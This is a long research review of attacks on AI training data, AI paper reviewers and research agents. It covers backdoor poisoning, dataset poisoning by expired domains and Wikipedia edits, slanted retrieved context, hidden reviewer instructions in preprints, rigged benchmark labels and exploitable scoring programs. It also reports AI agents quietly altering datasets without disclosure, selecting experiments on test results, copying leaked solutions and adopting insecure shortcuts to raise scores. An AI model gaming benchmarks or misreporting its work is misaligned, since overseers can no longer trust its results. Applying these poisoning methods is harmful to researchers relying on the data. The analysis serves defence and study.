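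An attacker may not need to poison half of the data if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models received more text, as is usual, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

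The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, which for this model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

Gibberish is much easier to learn than a biased review, because the model can produce the same kind of output whatever came before, without understanding the document. A corrupt reviewer has to summarise the actual paper, find plausible strengths and weaknesses, and change only its judgment. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Switching language requires coherent text but no judgment about content. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned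 examples. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the way developers build a specialised reviewer. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. However, the added examples were ordinary, harmless requests. The team always used equal numbers of poisoned and honest examples of harmful requests, so half the data on the targeted behaviour was poisoned. The result may not carry over to a reviewer's training set, where nearly all the clean examples are reviews and would directly oppose the planted behaviour.

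*AutoBackdoor* cannot settle whether the number or the share of poisoned papers matters, because higher poisoning rates in its reviewing experiment also meant more poisoned papers. Half of all 2,247 pairs would be about 1,120 papers, or 1.4% of a training set the size of OpenReviewer's. If the token limit left only 100 papers, half would be about 50. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the number of poisoned papers fixed and adding more and more honest reviews.

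### How outsiders reach training sets

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways an outsider could do it.

The first attack exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses. Large image collections often work this way, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright. The person who compiles the list sees one image at an address, but a researcher who downloads it years later may get another. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anybody can buy the name and decide what the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They estimated that gaining control of 0.01% of the images in either of two collections, each with hundreds of millions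 of images, would have cost $60 at 2023 prices.

The researchers bought expired domains themselves to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error message instead of images, so they poisoned nobody's data. In a separate test on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images in a collection of 400 million made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

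The second method, frontrunning, exploits datasets copied from a website at predictable times. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and many developers train on these. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits and snapshot times that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They acknowledge that account bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below this figure.

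A search for signs of split-view poisoning in two image collections found none. Nobody appears to have confirmed an attack on a collection of scientific papers since then.

### File hashes and their cost

The compiler of a dataset can guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash for each file, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The downloader recalculates each hash and discards any file that doesn't match.

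Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six now publish such hashes. They also added an option to check hashes to the most widely used download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem, though the paper does not report a change to Wikipedia's snapshots. Later results suggest that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows, which makes small gaps look more serious, at least for simple backdoors in text.

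Hash checks reject harmless changes as well as malicious ones. One image collection from 2018 contained 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites had probably resized or recompressed most of the others. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard about 60% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass that check.

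Frontrunning needs a different defence, because the false edit is already in the official copy when the publisher calculates its hash. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or it could wait before releasing a snapshot so that editors have time to remove false edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

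Because authors revise papers after review, a model may learn to connect a review with text that the reviewer never saw. Idahl and Ahmadi downloaded the earliest version of each paper they could find, since later versions may have fixed the faults that reviewers criticised. Zhu and colleagues preferred arXiv source files where these existed, but authors can update those at any time. If OpenReview published a hash of each paper as submitted, developers could check that they had the right version. They would have to drop papers whose original files are no longer available, and they could not tell from a hash whether the review was honest.

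## Slanted summaries of related work given to an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer trained on clean data can still read misleading material about a manuscript's field during a review. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested the effect by giving two language models summaries of related work that praised or disparaged the field. They call this contextual poisoning.

### One hundred papers and two pictures of a field

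For the test, Wang and colleagues randomly selected 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 from each of the conference's four decision categories: rejected papers, posters, spotlights (a distinction for stronger papers) and orals (the few selected for a talk). They converted the papers to text and removed anything that could identify the authors. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 then scored each paper from 0 to 10.

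Each model reviewed the same manuscript with no added framing, with summaries that presented the field as flourishing, and with summaries that presented it as stagnant. The table gives the average change from the unframed review, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Summaries of related work | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Field flourishing | +0.16 (+0.02 to +0.29) | +0.03 (−0.11 to +0.16) |
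| Field stagnant | −0.06 (−0.21 to +0.10) | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.17) |

Of the four shifts, only Gemini's rise and GPT's fall are statistically significant. Wang and colleagues report this correctly in the main text, but in a figure caption they write that positive context lifted scores "consistently", by up to 0.16 points. GPT's rise of 0.03 is indistinguishable from zero, so the caption fits only Gemini.

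Gemini's rise is also weak evidence. Its interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, which is the chance of a shift at least this large if the summaries made no difference. A common correction for running four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, a threshold that GPT's fall easily meets.

The paper describes no condition with neutral summaries, so part of each shift could come from giving the model more to read. Comparing the positive and negative conditions directly avoids most of this problem, because both add text. Both models gave higher scores when the summaries described a flourishing field, Gemini by 0.22 points and GPT by 0.34, though the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

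Wang and colleagues add that the effect appeared at every level of paper quality. But with only 25 papers in a category, the interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 0.3 points either way, which is as large as the biggest shift they found. Accepted papers made up three quarters of the sample, while ICLR accepted about a third of submissions that year.

A reviewer who learns that a field has stalled may reasonably doubt that another small improvement matters, and retrieval is meant to supply that kind of background. The fault is accepting the description without checking it. The test slanted only the general description of the field. A false summary stating that an earlier paper already contained the manuscript's main result would directly undermine its claim to novelty, and might well lower the score further.

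### Institutional labels, tone and rebuttals

The same paper reports three other probes on these manuscripts and models, which help to put the size of the shifts in proportion.

| Change to the review | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label: world-leading laboratory | +0.21 (+0.12 to +0.29) | +0.29 (+0.21 to +0.38) |
| Label: lesser-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |
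| Key claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Key claims reworded neutrally | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to +0.01) |
| Key claims reworded boldly | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
| Confident rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 (+0.35 to +0.48) | +0.65 (+0.58 to +0.71) |

GPT's score fell by 0.31 when the field was presented as stagnant, about half as much as when the paper appeared to come from a lesser-known institution. Gemini's rise of 0.16 is less than half its rise after an empty rebuttal. Authors can also gain more by editing their own text. Li, Davies and Gal (2026) did this and raised the scores two newer models gave by 1.31 and 0.88 points on a ten-point scale.

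The institutional label was a single sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a conference would normally control, so an author could not put it there. However, an AI reviewer that searches the web might find the manuscript's preprint, with the authors' names and employers on it. Something similar may already happen with people. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) compared ICLR papers that had the same reviewer scores and were close to the acceptance threshold. Papers with no author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower if a preprint had revealed who wrote them, but only 0.2 points lower if it had not. The gap does not prove bias, because the senior reviewers who made these decisions may have noticed real differences in quality that the scores missed.

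To test the effect of tone, Wang and colleagues reworded the key claims to sound cautious, bold or neutral. They conclude that the models penalise caution and treat bold wording much like the original. Their GPT results do not support this, since bold wording lowered scores almost as much as cautious wording did. Neutral rewording changed scores little in either model, which suggests that rewriting alone did not cause the drops. Neutral summaries would have provided the same check for contextual poisoning.

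In the rebuttal probe, the model first wrote its criticisms and then received a confident reply that contained no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.53 points on average, and none fell. The share of papers whose scores rose is given as 81% in the text but 89% in the caption. Both models raised their scores by more than the 0.36 points that ICLR (2025) reported for its discussion period, when authors could answer human reviewers with real evidence. The average ICLR paper score rose from 4.78 to 5.14, though some of that rise may reflect weak papers leaving the pool.

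### What a real attacker would still have to do

Wang and colleagues call their test a "practical proxy for retrieval poisoning". They wrote the summaries and gave them directly to the model, rather than planting a document in an index for a search program to find and rank above others. Retrieval poisoning requires that the text be retrieved and that the model rely on it. The test covers only the second condition.

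An attacker who wants AI reviewers to mark down papers on a rival method for training robots could write a survey that describes the method as a dead end. The survey would have to get into the collection that the reviewer searches. A preprint would probably not be enough if the reviewer is restricted to published work, as at AAAI-26.

The survey would then have to appear in searches for work related to manuscripts the attacker has not seen, alongside or ahead of genuine surveys with many more citations. This step is easier for an attacker who wants to help their own paper, because they know its exact wording and can write the planted text to match.

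Next, the slant has to survive processing. Many systems pass on an abstract or an extract, or have a language model condense the retrieved text, and a condensed version may keep the survey's results but drop its gloomy tone. Finally, the survey has to influence the reviewer even when it is read alongside other retrieved material. In the test by Wang and colleagues, every summary was slanted the same way. One slanted survey among nine honest papers would probably have less effect than ten slanted summaries, but they did not vary the proportion.

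A laboratory could test these steps together by comparing the scores an AI reviewer gives when it searches a clean copy of a scholarly index with those it gives when it searches an altered copy. It should also record how often the reviewer retrieves the planted papers, because a small average shift in scores could mean either that the reviewer rarely retrieved them or that they had little effect when it did.

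Wang and colleagues draw two further conclusions that their test cannot support. They present the test as verification that contaminated training data can skew a reviewer, but they did not train either model. They also warn that the effect of slanted material could accumulate over time. Retrieved material does not change the model, so the effect would grow only if more slanted documents entered the collection or developers later trained on the skewed reviews.

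### How many papers lie within 0.3 points of acceptance

A shift of 0.3 points can change the decision only for papers near the acceptance line. Published scores allow a rough estimate of how many such papers there are.

According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 statistics*, compiled from the conference's public records, the 3,703 accepted papers had an average score of 6.43 (standard deviation 0.68), and the 4,911 rejected papers averaged 4.77 (standard deviation 0.92). If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a paper that scored about 5.7 was equally likely to be accepted or rejected, and roughly 1,500 of the 8,614 papers, or 17%, scored within 0.3 points of that.

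A negative slant can hurt only the roughly half of these papers that are above the line, or 9% of all papers. Some of those would still be accepted, because ICLR has no fixed cut-off. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that ICLR accepted 32.7% of papers with averages between 5 and 6, using data from 2017 to 2025. Under the bell-curve assumption, losing 0.3 points would lower the chance of acceptance for a paper at 5.7 from 50% to about 31%.

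The estimate is rough because real averages come in steps. When four reviewers give whole numbers, the possible averages are a quarter of a point apart, so many papers share the same value and a small change in the assumed line can move hundreds of them in or out of the band. Ibrahim and colleagues used a wider band, half a standard deviation on each side of the line, and counted 3,613 papers in it for 2025.

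These figures also assume that the paper's average score moves by 0.3. If the AI reviewer is one of four and its score falls by 0.31, the average falls by only about 0.08. Around 200 papers, or 2%, were within that distance above the line.

ICLR 2026 allowed only six ratings, two points apart, so a reviewer could not lower a score by 0.31. An average fall of that size would mean that about 15% of reviews dropped by one level. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) ranks that year's submissions by average rating and finds that the outcome of about 30% would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved by one level. Multiplying the two shares suggests that the outcome would change for about 5% of submissions. This is an upper estimate for a negative slant, which cannot change the outcome for a paper already below the acceptance line. The 30% is a share of 18,789 submissions, which seem to include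 many withdrawn papers, since ICLR counts only 13,763 decisions to accept or reject. Withdrawn papers tend to have low scores, so the share of outcomes that would flip may be higher among the papers that remained.

A point from an AI reviewer may also count for more or less than a point from a person. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several review systems and found that one of them, AgentReview, mostly gave scores between 4 and 6. With scores this close together, a gain of 0.3 points could move a paper ahead of many others. That gain would matter most at a conference like Agents4Science, which rejected most papers based on the models' scores alone. At AAAI-26 the AI review contained no score, so a slanted summary could have had an effect only through the review's wording, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

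### One paper or a whole field

Human reviewers disagree by far more than 0.3 points. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that two ICLR reviewers of the same paper gave the same score only 33.9% of the time, and that a paper's highest and lowest scores differed by 3.1 points on average. An unusually harsh reviewer lowers a paper's score more than any slanted summary in the test did.

The attack is also unreliable for a single paper. If GPT scored each manuscript once per condition, the interval around its average fall of 0.31 points implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.7. In that case, many papers must have lost much more than 0.31 points, and many others lost nothing or gained. Part of this spread is probably ordinary variation between runs of the same model. With this much spread, a conference could not detect the slant by comparing one paper's scores with and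 without retrieved material.

Random differences between reviewers largely cancel out over many papers, but a consistent slant remains. If 400 papers on one topic each lose 0.3 points on average, the topic as a whole falls behind. Slanted summaries would therefore be more useful to someone who wanted to hold back a line of research than to an author seeking one acceptance. A company with a competing method could have this motive, as could researchers whose field competes for places at the same conference.

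### Confirmed attacks on collections of papers

Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that "no confirmed attacks have specifically targeted academic paper datasets". It is uncertain whether this still holds, but the closest documented cases are of a different kind. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey from September 2026, cites a July 2025 audit that found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 arXiv preprints. Each instruction concerned the review of its own preprint.

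Those preprints could still affect other reviews, because an AI reviewer that retrieved one as related work would read its hidden instruction while judging another manuscript and might follow it. The bixonimania preprints came closer to an attack on a collection, but the team planted them to test chatbots.

An attack like the one Wang and colleagues simulated would be hard to confirm. An investigator would have to find the slanted documents, show that their authors meant to mislead, and connect the documents to particular reviews. Intent would be hard to show because a survey that calls a field stagnant may be its author's honest opinion. If conferences logged every document their AI reviewers retrieved, investigators could more easily connect slanted documents to reviews, and people could then review the affected manuscripts again.

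## Altered and faulty benchmarks in automated research

Slanted summaries move an AI reviewer's score by a fraction of a point. An altered benchmark can change which method a research agent reports as better, which puts a false result in the manuscript before anyone reviews it.

An agent usually takes from a benchmark the items and their answer key, any accompanying files, a scoring program, and a description that lists earlier results. Wrong labels in the answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If answers leak, a method can score well by copying them. A biased scoring program might accept one method's answer format and reject another's. A misleading description can lead an agent to use the benchmark for something it does not measure, or to compare its method with a record score that no method achieved.

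### Reversing a ranking with eleven labels

Three altered answers were enough to reverse the ranking in the earlier example with 100 tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice items, and method A is right on 800 of them and method B on 780. Both are right on 710, A alone on 90, and B alone on 70. An attacker picks 11 of the 90 items that only A got right and changes the answer key to match B's wrong answers. A now scores 789 and B scores 791, so changing 1.1% of the labels has reversed the ranking.

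Each changed label takes one correct answer from method A and gives one to method B, so the attacker can put B ahead by changing slightly more than half as many labels as the number of items by which A leads. A larger benchmark doesn't make this harder if the best methods are still only 20 items apart.

A significance test makes the attack harder. Because both methods answer the same items, the usual test uses only the 160 items that just one of them got right. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 would occur by chance more than one time in ten. A careful agent would therefore report no clear winner either before the attack or after it, when the split is 79 to 81. To give B a lead that passes the usual 5% threshold, the attacker would have to change 23 labels, only 2.3% of the benchmark, for a split of 67 to 93.

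The attacker also has to know which items only method A gets right. They can find out by running both methods if these are public, but not if the agent invents method A during the project. Changing 11 labels at random would take about nine correct answers away from each method and leave the ranking unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know the methods could still favour a family of them, for example by changing the answer key to match one language model's mistakes. Methods built on that model would then tend to score higher.

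### How two research agents chose and used benchmarks

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, September 2025) examined how research agents handle benchmarks when there is no attacker. It tested two open-source systems. Agent Laboratory takes a research idea through a literature review, a plan, experiments and a report, with as much human help as the user wants. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and writes a paper without human help.

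The team invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have memorised its answers. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that predicts the label.

A researcher can make a method look good by testing it only on easy datasets. The team built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled their order in every run. It told the systems the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. It then asked them to choose four of the datasets.

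Agent Laboratory ignored the datasets' difficulty and usually chose the first four listed. It made 945 explicit choices in 1,000 runs, and 82.4% of them were these four. A system choosing at random would pick exactly those four about once in 4,845 runs. The share was still 79.6% when the team removed the earlier scores.

The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the earlier scores. Without them, its choices were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest level. With them, 47.1% were at the easiest level. Each condition produced 1,000 research ideas, and these figures cover only the 308 and 350 that named a dataset.

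**Data leakage.** A test score means little if the method was developed with information from the test items. To detect this, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either only in the validation and test sets or in the training set too. A method that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so its test accuracy cannot exceed 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

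Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each completed 20 runs. Neither used the test labels in any run, but both sometimes changed the data. Agent Laboratory once scored 71% against a ceiling of 70% because it had used only part of the benchmark, and in another run it made up a dataset to save time. Neither paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the data or invented its own in five runs, whose scores included three of 100%, and its papers did not always disclose this.

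**Metric misuse.** A dishonest researcher can calculate several measures of success and report only the most flattering. The team defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. The team mislabelled selected test items so that one score came out lower than the other. It also varied which score the instructions mentioned first, and ran each of the four combinations ten times.

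The measures Agent Laboratory reported depended on their order in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the colour measure would have looked better. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 40% to 70% of runs, depending on the combination, and in 30% to 60% it reported neither, substituting something else, such as its training loss. The team found no sign that either system chose measures to flatter its results.

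**Selection after the fact.** Both systems run many experiments and use a language model to decide which one to develop further or report. The team took sets of five finished experiments in which the same experiment had the best training, validation and test results. It then swapped the test results so that this experiment had the worst test score and the worst experiment had the best. A system that selects only on training and validation results would make the same choice as before.

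| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original results | The AI Scientist v2, test results inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 was evidently using the test results to select experiments. Avoiding an experiment with excellent validation results and a terrible test score can be legitimate, since that combination suggests a mistake in the code, but this would not explain why the system chose the worst experiment about half the time.

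Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported score even without an attacker. If an agent tests 20 methods on 1,000 items, each method has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 82.4%. That gain is larger than the two-point difference between methods A and B.

### What these habits would give an attacker

Agent Laboratory tends to choose benchmarks near the top of a list, so an attacker could try to get an altered benchmark listed early. In the experiment, the list was part of the instructions, so it is only a guess that the agent would treat search results the same way. To make The AI Scientist v2 more likely to choose the benchmark, an attacker could add a line to its description claiming a high earlier score. The order of the measures in a description could influence which ones Agent Laboratory reports.

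An attacker who has changed the answer key would benefit most from an agent's habit of selecting on test results. An agent that checks these results throughout its work keeps whichever variant best fits the altered key and builds the next experiment on it. The attacker does not need to predict the agent's method, because this selection moves it towards methods that agree with the false labels. If the agent instead left the test set alone until the end, it would still report a wrong score, but it would have developed its method on validation data that the attacker may not have touched.

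An agent's unrecorded changes to the data would both help and hinder the attacker. An agent that uses a small part of a benchmark may leave out the altered items by accident. But if its paper says it used the whole benchmark, an investigator who later discovers the altered items could wrongly conclude that they affected the result.

### Finding the faults from logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find these failures in finished projects. For each of the four failures, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. When the systems had rarely or never produced a failure on their own, as with data leakage, the team added it to the code and logs by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper with its code and the logs of the whole process.

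| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was almost useless for detecting these faults. An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript would probably do no better, and human referees usually have only the manuscript too. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the logs and code of AI-generated research.

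The audit would still need human follow-up. Given logs and code, the model detected 78.3% of the faulty cases but also flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. If one submission in ten had such a fault, 1,000 submissions would produce about 78 correct alarms and 270 false ones. The faults added by hand may also be easier to spot than those an agent makes by itself, and the test covered projects from only two systems.

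An agent's logs and code would not reveal an altered answer key or a doctored dataset, so someone has to check the labels directly.

### Errors that survived expert review

Benchmarks often contain wrong answers that no attacker put there, and how long these go unnoticed gives some idea of how long deliberate changes could last. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check the result. Three experts reviewed every candidate problem before OpenAI published the selected 500 in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in the benchmark.

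OpenAI reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not specify. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose only problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems that o3 solved.

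The audit also found leaked answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the software's release notes, which contained the missing detail.

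OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

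By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Models may have passed others by guessing luckily or copying answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

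FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, written by experts and reviewed by other experts. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final share at 42%, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed.

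The second review may have used a narrower definition of an error, but the gap between 5% and 42% suggests that experts also missed many errors. Most FrontierMath problems are private, which makes it harder for models to memorise the answers but also means that few outsiders can notice a mistake.

Correcting FrontierMath raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Accidental errors usually hurt all strong models to a similar degree. In the worked example, the attacker chose errors that reversed the ranking while affecting only 1.1% of the labels. The number of errors in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how wrong its rankings can be.

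### What item statistics can find

All these audits relied on people or AI agents reading individual problems. A benchmark's maintainer can also search for suspicious items by comparing the results of many models. On a sound item, strong models should be right more often than weak ones. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, describes this with a formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

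Here θ is a model's overall ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a is negative, strong models do worse on the item than weak ones, which often means the answer key is wrong.

Suppose nine of the ten strongest models and four of the ten weakest answer an item correctly. If somebody changes the answer key to a common wrong answer, perhaps one of the strong models and four of the weak ones will match it. The value of *a* becomes negative, and the maintainer can ask a person to check the item. The maintainer can run this calculation on thousands of items without knowing the subject.

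In the example with 11 changed labels, this would work if most strong models agreed with method A on the altered items. A careful attacker would choose items on which strong models disagree, so that the altered key still matched several of them and the statistics looked like those of ordinary difficult questions. Tests that reject every correct solution are also hard to recognise, because all models fail them, as they would fail a problem that is too hard. Leaked answers can leave a different sign, since a model may solve very hard items while failing easier ones, as with the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 should not have been able to solve.

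Screening is most useful for deciding which items people should read first. The SWE-bench Pro audit used a filter more elaborate than a formula, and engineers confirmed faults in 249 (87%) of the 286 tasks it flagged. But they did not review the other 445 tasks, so nobody knows how many faults the filter missed. A maintainer could measure how often screening misses faults by changing some labels in a private copy of the benchmark and counting how many of the changes it finds.

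### Scoring programs that accept false success

Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can give a high score to a method that solves nothing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing system that uses a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, including answers that the tested agent could access and scoring programs that relied on output the agent could change. On nine of the ten, BenchJack obtained a nearly perfect score without completing a single task.

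An AI system can exploit these flaws without anyone telling it to. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of two coding models, states that all four agent benchmarks they used were vulnerable to some degree, because models could find reference solutions in the tasks' saved histories or on the web. The developers removed the saved histories before testing and sent their corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers. They also mention evidence that entries on public leaderboards had exploited such weaknesses.

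A research agent tries many variants of a method and keeps the one with the highest score. If a variant happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring program, it will outscore every variant that doesn't, and the agent may describe it as a better method. An attacker who contributes to a benchmark could introduce such a flaw on purpose, and it would look like the flaws that BenchJack found in other benchmarks.

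Maintainers can repair many of these weaknesses before release. Wang and colleagues had BenchJack alternately find and fix flaws in four benchmarks that had no fatal design faults. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. These results show resistance to BenchJack, but another auditor might find flaws it misses.

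### Benchmarks designed to corrupt an agent

Two experiments from autumn 2026 used hostile benchmarks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied coding agents that improve themselves by attempting a benchmark's tasks, examining their failures, and editing their own instructions or tools before trying again. The attacker controls only the benchmark. In the main test, a program could pass only by switching off a security check that confirms a website's identity.

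The team then gave the altered agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which switching off the check was unnecessary and unsafe. Two of the three agents, SICA and Hyperagents, applied the trick that had worked on the benchmark to these tasks too. They wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts after every poisoned run, but in none after runs on a clean version of the benchmark.

The attack on the third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, worked only after the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions, which originally called for general improvements rather than changes suited to particular tasks. Even then, it succeeded with only one of the three language models they tried. Instructions to make general improvements may therefore offer some protection.

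SICA's committee of three language-model reviewers, which checks each proposed change, approved the insecure rule. In runs with one model, all three reviewers recommended making the rule universal because it raised the benchmark score. Later training on a clean benchmark did not remove it. SICA still wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts, and the modified Darwin Gödel Machine did so in 28 of 30. A benchmark designed to penalise the insecure code reduced the modified Darwin Gödel Machine's count to eight.

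*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack on models that learn from benchmark data. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor with data that also raises the benchmark score, so that a developer has a reason to use the data. The team tested two small open models on three tasks, with five ways for the data to reach training. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger.

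The result shows that scores can rise despite poison in the training data, but not that the poison caused the rise. On two of the three tasks, the team compared each trained model with the same model before any additional training, so clean data would probably have raised the score as well. In some cases the model also trained on the test items. The team ran each combination only once.

A perplexity filter was again of little use, catching at most 2.8% of the poisoned items when set to flag 5% of the clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that looking for unusually predictable items might work better.

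A research agent that trains models and keeps whatever raises the score behaves much like the developer in this attack. If a benchmark rewarded skipping a check, the agent could also pick up a bad working habit, as the coding agents did. No experiment testing this on a paper-writing agent appears to have been published by early October 2026. The rates for coding agents and small models justify running one, but they don't establish the rate for paper-writing agents.

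### Rigged leaderboards

Research agents and their users also rely on leaderboards, which rank models by their results, to choose which model to build on or compare with. A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many of a leaderboard's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. The paper assumes that training on a task makes the model the best at that task and doesn't change its results on the others.

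The number of tasks needed depends on how the leaderboard combines them. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model would need 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores. It would need 22 if the ranking used the mean win rate, the share of rival models it beats on each task, averaged over the tasks.

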